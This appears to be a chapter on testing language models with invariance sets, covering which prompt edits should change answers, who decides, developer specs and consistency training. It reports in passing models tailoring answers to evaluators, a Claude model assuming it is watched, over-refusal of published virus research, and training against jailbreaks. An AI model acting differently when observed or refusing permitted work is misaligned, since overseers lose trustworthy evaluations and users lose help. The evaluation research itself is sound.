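The direction of the changes is one clue. Suppose an edit flips 20 verdicts on the weak stories. If ten go from "ready" to "not ready" and ten go the other way, chance could easily explain the even split. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur only about 4% of the time. The flip rate is the same in both cases, so the tester has to count each direction separately.

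van Nuenen and Sachdeva found both patterns. Under surface edits, verdicts moved about equally in each direction. Under viewpoint edits, the models blamed one person less often, and more often blamed everyone or no one. The viewpoint edits therefore changed something that the models responded to in an orderly way, though not necessarily the viewpoint, since the vocabulary and answer labels changed too.

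Answers can shift in one direction after an irrelevant edit because the model has a habit of saying "no". Sensible changes after a relevant edit can also cancel out across the set, for example if removing a sentence takes away an excuse in one story and an accusation in another. The tester has to read some of the items to tell these changes apart from noise.

A stronger sign is that the model's responses change in line with a reason the tester gave in advance. If stakes matter because of possible harm, a cautious model should decline more requests as the harm increases from a bruise to a broken leg to a death, but not when the tester only adds alarming words. Model A would pass this check and model C would fail it. If the changes match the reason across several wordings, the edit probably belongs on the relevant list. If they follow a particular word or the position of an option, the tester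 has probably found a wording effect.

The size of a change matters too, because a model can move in the right direction but too far. *BASIL* (2025) measures how far a model's change in belief departs from the change its other stated beliefs would justify. This works best when a tester can put numbers on the evidence, but *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) notes that the numbers needed are usually unknown in ordinary conversation. For most edits, a tester can predict only the direction of the change and perhaps a rough upper limit on its size.

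A model's own explanation is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. In one of the Reddit dilemmas, the narrator tries to talk his girlfriend out of drinking tea because caffeine makes her anxious. When the edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from saying no one was at fault to blaming him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained that he was "overstepping boundaries". But he had pressed her in the same way in the original, so this reason can't account for the change.

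The edit did change the narrator's attitude. He doubted himself in the original but seemed sure he was right in the edited version. His confidence afterwards is irrelevant if the trait is judging whether an act was wrong, in which case the models failed, but it is relevant if the trait includes judging his willingness to reflect. A tester can often find the point of dispute by asking which fact in the explanation is true of only one version.

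The last sign is that the ranking of models reverses when the tester reclassifies an edit. The table pools van Nuenen and Sachdeva's published flip rates in two ways and averages each pool, giving every edit equal weight.

| Model | Flip rate if all eleven edits are irrelevant | Flip rate if the two viewpoint edits are relevant, so the score leaves them out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.7% | 10.5% |
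| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.9% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.0% | 9.2% |

GPT-4.1 is the steadiest model in the first column and the least steady in the second, while Qwen goes from last to first. The differences are small, but correcting for sampling noise would not make GPT-4.1 the steadiest model in the second column. Its verdicts varied least when the researchers repeated the same prompt, so noise accounts for less of its flip rate than of the other models' rates.

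Given the reversal, anyone who calls GPT-4.1 the steadiest of the four is relying on a decision about whether viewpoint is relevant and needs to defend it. The reversal does not show which decision is correct. Testers can check whether a ranking depends on such decisions, without running the models again, by recalculating it with each disputed edit included and then left out. If the order stays the same, they can report it without settling the dispute.

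## Who decides, and how to record the decision

If a ranking of models depends on how one edit is classified, it matters who classifies it. In the test with the hundred weak stories, the tester, the company that built the model, magazine editors and the writers could all claim a say in whether a writer's age or language should affect the verdict.

| Who decides | Source of authority | Likely mistake |
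|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Makes the claim and knows what the test is for | Overlooks information that an edit gives away, or picks edits that suit the claim |
| Developer | Knows how it intends the model to behave | Treats its own intentions as the definition of the trait |
| Domain experts | Know which facts change the right answer | Assume that knowing medicine or law settles what honesty or caution requires |
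| People affected | Know how they read an answer and what it costs them | Prefer pleasant answers, or speak for others who want something else |
| Regulators | Can forbid a distinction or require one | Cover only what a law can easily define |
| Tested model | Can show how it interpreted a prompt | Gives the account that its training favoured |

An edit can imply more than the researcher intends. Lin describes work by Gui and Toubia, who told a model that a product cost $8 instead of $5. The model responded as if competitors' prices and past prices had changed too, and at first its simulated customers became more likely to buy as the price rose. A researcher who changed only one number could easily miss this.

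Experts can check for some of these mistakes, as two did for the moral scenarios of Kilov, Guyot and colleagues. But a pharmacist who knows which doses are dangerous has no special knowledge of whether a chatbot should believe a stranger who claims to be a nurse.

The people affected rarely get a direct say. In one exception, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list several changes the company made to its rules for model behaviour in September 2025 after gathering public input. But the people who take part in such a process may differ from those who use the model most or have the most to lose from a bad answer.

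Regulators can decide by law which groups an audit must compare. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have an auditor compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity. It does not require comparisons by age or disability, so a tool could pass the audit and still treat older applicants unfairly.

The tested model is the least independent of the six. *Claude’s constitution* sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models. According to *Claude’s Constitution*, a page in a third-party guide, four Claude models each read the document and answered 25 times whether they endorsed it. Claude Mythos Preview began with "yes" every time, while Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed it in 48% of its answers and Haiku 4.5 in 16%. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, so a model's endorsement may show only that the training worked. A model may also tailor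 its answers to an evaluator. In a small informal test of 30 conversations, described in *What does Claude do when it knows you're watching?*, a Claude model consistently said it assumed it was being watched.

None of the six should decide the whole list. Experts can best judge whether an edit changes the relevant facts, and fluent readers can best judge whether two wordings mean the same thing. Whoever makes the claim defines the trait and has to defend that definition.

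### What developers want to keep constant

Developers have the most influence in practice because they both train the model and describe how it should behave. OpenAI describes this in its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganised the document around five values on October 29, 2026.

Some of its rules classify edits almost directly. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, explains that the model should adapt its style to the user's language, culture and preferences but remain objective. Users can explicitly ask for a particular point of view, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. The French technology site Clubic gives an example in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. A user who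 has said they are a committed Democrat should still get the arguments on both sides of a Supreme Court decision, unless they ask for a partisan view.

Another of Clubic's examples shows that the same background can be relevant to one request and irrelevant to the next. A user has asked ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If they later ask for a chocolate fondant, ChatGPT should check that they mean it, but it should not check if they ask for cupcakes for their child's class.

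The Spec also ranks instructions, and this ranking can help a tester classify edits. The table follows the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz finds the ranking fundamentally unchanged in the current version (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

| Level of the rule | What can override it | What should not override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nothing in the conversation | Any persona or instruction |
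| System | OpenAI | A developer's or user's instruction |
| Developer default | A developer's explicit instruction | A user's instruction |
| User default | A user's or developer's explicit instruction | A hint about what the user wants |
| Guideline | An instruction or a hint | Details that give no reason to depart from it |

For example, avoiding swear words is a guideline, and a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides it without mentioning swearing. The same request could not override a root rule. But the ranking covers only attempts to override a rule, so an edit that changes the facts, such as how dangerous a chemical is, can change the right answer under a rule at any level.

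OpenAI also has a root-level rule, which Mowshowitz quotes, that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. An agent that deletes files carelessly because the system looks like a practice copy breaks this rule. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since direct effects matter too.

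In its constitution, Anthropic wants Claude to behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing or observing it. Claude may change its tone or play a persona, but its underlying values should stay constant.

These documents leave many disputed edits unsettled. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Should Empower People to Explore, Debate, and Create Without Arbitrary Restrictions* (2025) quotes a rule from an earlier Model Spec that the assistant should uphold fairness by "considering relevant context and ignoring irrelevant details". A tester applying this rule still has to work out which details are irrelevant. The rule helps more where it gives an exception, such as a legal age limit for a service. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in the current Spec because their answers are so clear that they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases.

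### What a test based on these documents measures

A test based on a developer's document measures how well the model follows that document. If ChatGPT gives the Democrat both sides, it has followed OpenAI's rule. Whether it has also been fair depends on whether the rule is a good account of fairness.

Such a test is still useful because it shows whether a company's models behave as the company has publicly said they should. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept that their models do not always do so. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI described a set of prompts, made with help from models and expert reviewers, for testing how well its models follow each principle.

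The guide to Claude covers a similar test in *Constitutional Adherence*. One failure in that test was excessive caution, such as refusing to discuss published research on viruses. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the answers, so Anthropic had trained the judge as well as writing the standard and training the tested models on it. If the judge and the tested model misunderstood a principle in the same way, the mistake would not appear in the score.

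A tester also needs to record which version of the document the test used. OpenAI revised the Model Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026, and some of the changes affect how to classify an edit. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which include more caution about dangerous activities and some kinds of roleplay. Adding "I'm 15" to a request is therefore a relevant edit in a test of whether a model follows those principles.

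The tester must also specify which part of the answer should stay constant. For example, in a test of political even-handedness that Anthropic published in November 2025, the model receives pairs of requests on the same political topic from opposing points of view. A pair might ask for one essay in favour of a higher minimum wage and another against it. The essays have to reach opposite conclusions, so a second model compares their quality, for instance whether the first model engaged equally with both requests, and checks separately for refusals.

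Swapping the political side should therefore change the essay's content but not the effort the model puts into it. Even this depends on the topic. If one request asks for evidence that vaccines cause autism and the other for evidence that they don't, an honest model cannot make both cases equally strong. Before the model answers anything, someone has to decide which topics are open to reasonable disagreement, and that decision affects the score.

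### When the invariance set becomes a training target

A developer can also use an invariance set to train a model. In consistency training, the developer takes a prompt x, records the model's answer y, and then makes an edit e that should not matter. Training adjusts the model to make y more likely as an answer to the edited prompt, which means reducing

loss = −log P(y | e(x))

where P(y | e(x)) is the probability that the model gives to y after reading the edited prompt. The loss is zero when the model is certain to give the same answer.

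*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* applied this method to disguised harmful requests as well as the sycophancy questions described earlier. A second version trains the model's internal activity, instead of its answers, to be similar for the two prompts. In both versions, the developer needs a list of edits that should make no difference, but no answer key.

The method will also teach the model to ignore a relevant edit if the list contains one. Model A from the earlier example declines more requests when more is at stake. If a developer trains it to answer the same 100 requests alike at both levels of stakes, it will learn to ignore the stakes.

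| | Declines at low stakes | Declines at high stakes | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 80 | 60% |
| After training on its low-stakes answers | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| After training on its high-stakes answers | 80 | 80 | 0% |

In the second row, the model now complies with 60 dangerous requests that it used to decline. In the third, it declines 60 requests that it used to handle safely. If the developer scores the model against the same list that caused the damage, both results will look like a complete success. A directional test, which checks whether the model refuses more often when the stakes are high, would reveal the problem.

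The training can also spread mistakes in the original answers. For example, the model might tell a polite writer that a weak story is "ready". If the developer uses that answer as the target for rude writers too, the model will learn to give them the same wrong answer.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* reports a loss of responsiveness to evidence, which suggests that this kind of harm can occur in practice. A developer should therefore check the list for relevant edits before training on it, and hold some edits out of training to test later whether the model has learned anything more general.

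### A procedure for recording the decision

The tester can make the choice of edits easier to check by recording it before the first run. Lin recommends that researchers preregister their measurement methods, which means filing a dated plan in advance, but notes that this is still rare. A record for an invariance set could follow these steps:

1. Write down the claim, the rule for the trait and exactly which response the test will score.
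2. List every edit with its full wording. For each one, predict the effect and give a reason based on the rule.
3. Mark the disputed edits. For each, state which definition of the trait makes it relevant, which makes it irrelevant, and who made the decision.
4. Date the record, mention any trial runs, and give a copy to somebody outside the project.
5. Run the test, including repeated runs of the unedited prompts.
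6. Report the result for each edit, then the overall score under every defensible classification.
7. Reclassify an edit only on evidence other than its score, and leave the old classification in the record.

The last step still lets the tester follow up surprising results. If an edit to the post about body image flips many verdicts, the tester may find that it deleted the narrator's weight. That deletion, rather than the number of flips, is a good reason to reclassify the edit, because a reader can confirm it without knowing how any model answered. The tester should also look for similar deletions among the edits that the model passed.

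### A complete entry: from English to Japanese

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model is direct with writers, and one edit translates the request from English into Japanese. Everything in the entry, including the editors' letters, is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | The default assistant is direct with adults who ask whether a story is ready to publish |
| **Edit** | The request is in Japanese instead of English. The story stays in English. Both requests say that the writer lives in Japan, is fluent in both languages and wants a reply in the language of the request |
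| **First score: clear** | Two fluent readers, working separately, find the same verdict in the reply |
| **Second score: blunt** | The first sentence gives the verdict without a softening phrase |
| **Definition 1: directness means giving a clear verdict** | Irrelevant. Prediction: the number of clear verdicts stays the same, apart from sampling noise. Reason: a verdict can be clear in either language |
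| **Definition 2: directness means being equally blunt with everyone** | Irrelevant. Prediction: the number of blunt verdicts stays the same, apart from sampling noise. Reason: the rule makes no exception for language |
| **Definition 3: directness means being as blunt as editors usually are in that language** | Relevant. Prediction: 45 to 65 blunt verdicts out of 100 in Japanese. Reason: editors were blunt in 80% of a sample of letters in English and 55% of a sample in Japanese |
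| **Status** | Disputed |
| **Who decided** | The researcher wrote the definitions, two translators approved the request, and three editors collected the letters |
| **Grounds for reclassifying** | A fault in the translation, or a better sample of letters |

The entry has two scores because directness can mean either clarity or bluntness. The readers have to judge the Japanese replies in Japanese. A reply that publication "would be a little difficult" may sound undecided in a literal English translation, but a Japanese reader may take it as a plain no.

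Both requests place the writer in Japan so that the test changes only the language. Lin criticises a study in cultural psychology that changed language and cultural identity together, using Chinese for simulated Chinese participants and English for simulated Americans. A tester who also wants to measure the effect of country would need two more versions, one in each language, from a writer in the United States.

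The test then gives these results:

| Score | English | Japanese | Stories whose score changed | Stories whose score changed when the English request ran again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear verdict | 92 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 6 | 5 |
| Blunt verdict | 80 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 47 | 6 |

Under the first definition, the model is steady, because translating a request changed barely more scores than rerunning it. Under the second, its directness depends heavily on language. Under the third, bluntness was predicted to fall to between 45 and 65, but it fell further, to 35.

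The tester should report all three results. Together, they mean that the model gives clear verdicts in both languages but is less blunt in Japanese, even compared with the editors. In a test of conformity to the Model Spec, OpenAI's rule that style may vary with language and culture is a reason to prefer the first or third definition. A researcher who wanted to know whether the model treats everyone alike would not have to follow that rule.

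The model's own score of 35 for Japanese would not justify changing the prediction afterwards, though the tester may be tempted to decide that the number was reasonable. A larger sample of letters would justify a change if the editors in it were blunt only a third of the time.

### Does this let anyone defend any result?

A critic could object that a tester who can choose among three definitions can defend any result, by calling an edit relevant if the model's answers change and irrelevant if they don't.

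The record makes this harder because the tester has to commit to a prediction under each definition. In the example, the model failed under two of the three. Each definition also applies to every edit in the test. A tester can classify five disputed edits as relevant or irrelevant in 2⁵ = 32 ways and, if free to choose, could probably find one that gives a flattering score. If the classifications have to follow from three written definitions, the tester can report at most three overall scores.

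The objection still has some force. A tester can still choose three bad definitions, although readers can see them and propose a fourth. A tester could also run the whole test privately and then write "predictions" that match the results. This risk is greater with language models than with people because, as Lin points out, researchers can easily try many prompts, settings and scoring methods and report only the combination that worked. Readers can't detect private runs from a dated record. Having another team repeat the test with new stories is a better safeguard, because predictions fitted to the first team's results may fail on the new stories.

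### Would a fixed standard list be simpler?

The opposite objection is that this record-keeping is unnecessary and the field should agree on one list of irrelevant edits. A shared list would make results from different laboratories easier to compare and stop testers from choosing edits that suit their claims. Lin supports something close to this, calling for collections of validated prompts and professional standards for reliability.

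But Lin also gives the main reason why a list is not enough. Under the standards that psychologists use for tests, validity is a property of a particular interpretation of a score, not of the test itself. Changing the stakes stated in a prompt, for instance, belongs on a list of meaning-preserving changes for tests of factual honesty, but not on one for tests of caution. Even a well-chosen list would become less informative over time, because developers could train their models on it. Lin also notes that using identical prompts in every condition gives the researcher more control but can introduce linguistic or cultural bias, while adapting them may measure the trait better but makes the comparison less exact.

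A fixed list works best for edits that carry almost no information, such as reversing the options or replacing the labels 1 and 2 with A and B. Testers could use these edits for most traits and record only the exceptions.

Laboratories could agree on which disputed edits to test without agreeing on how to classify them. They might all test the same change of language, the same claim to be a nurse and the same increase in stakes, and publish the results for each edit separately. A reader who rejects a laboratory's definition of directness or caution could then recalculate the score under a different definition without rerunning the models.
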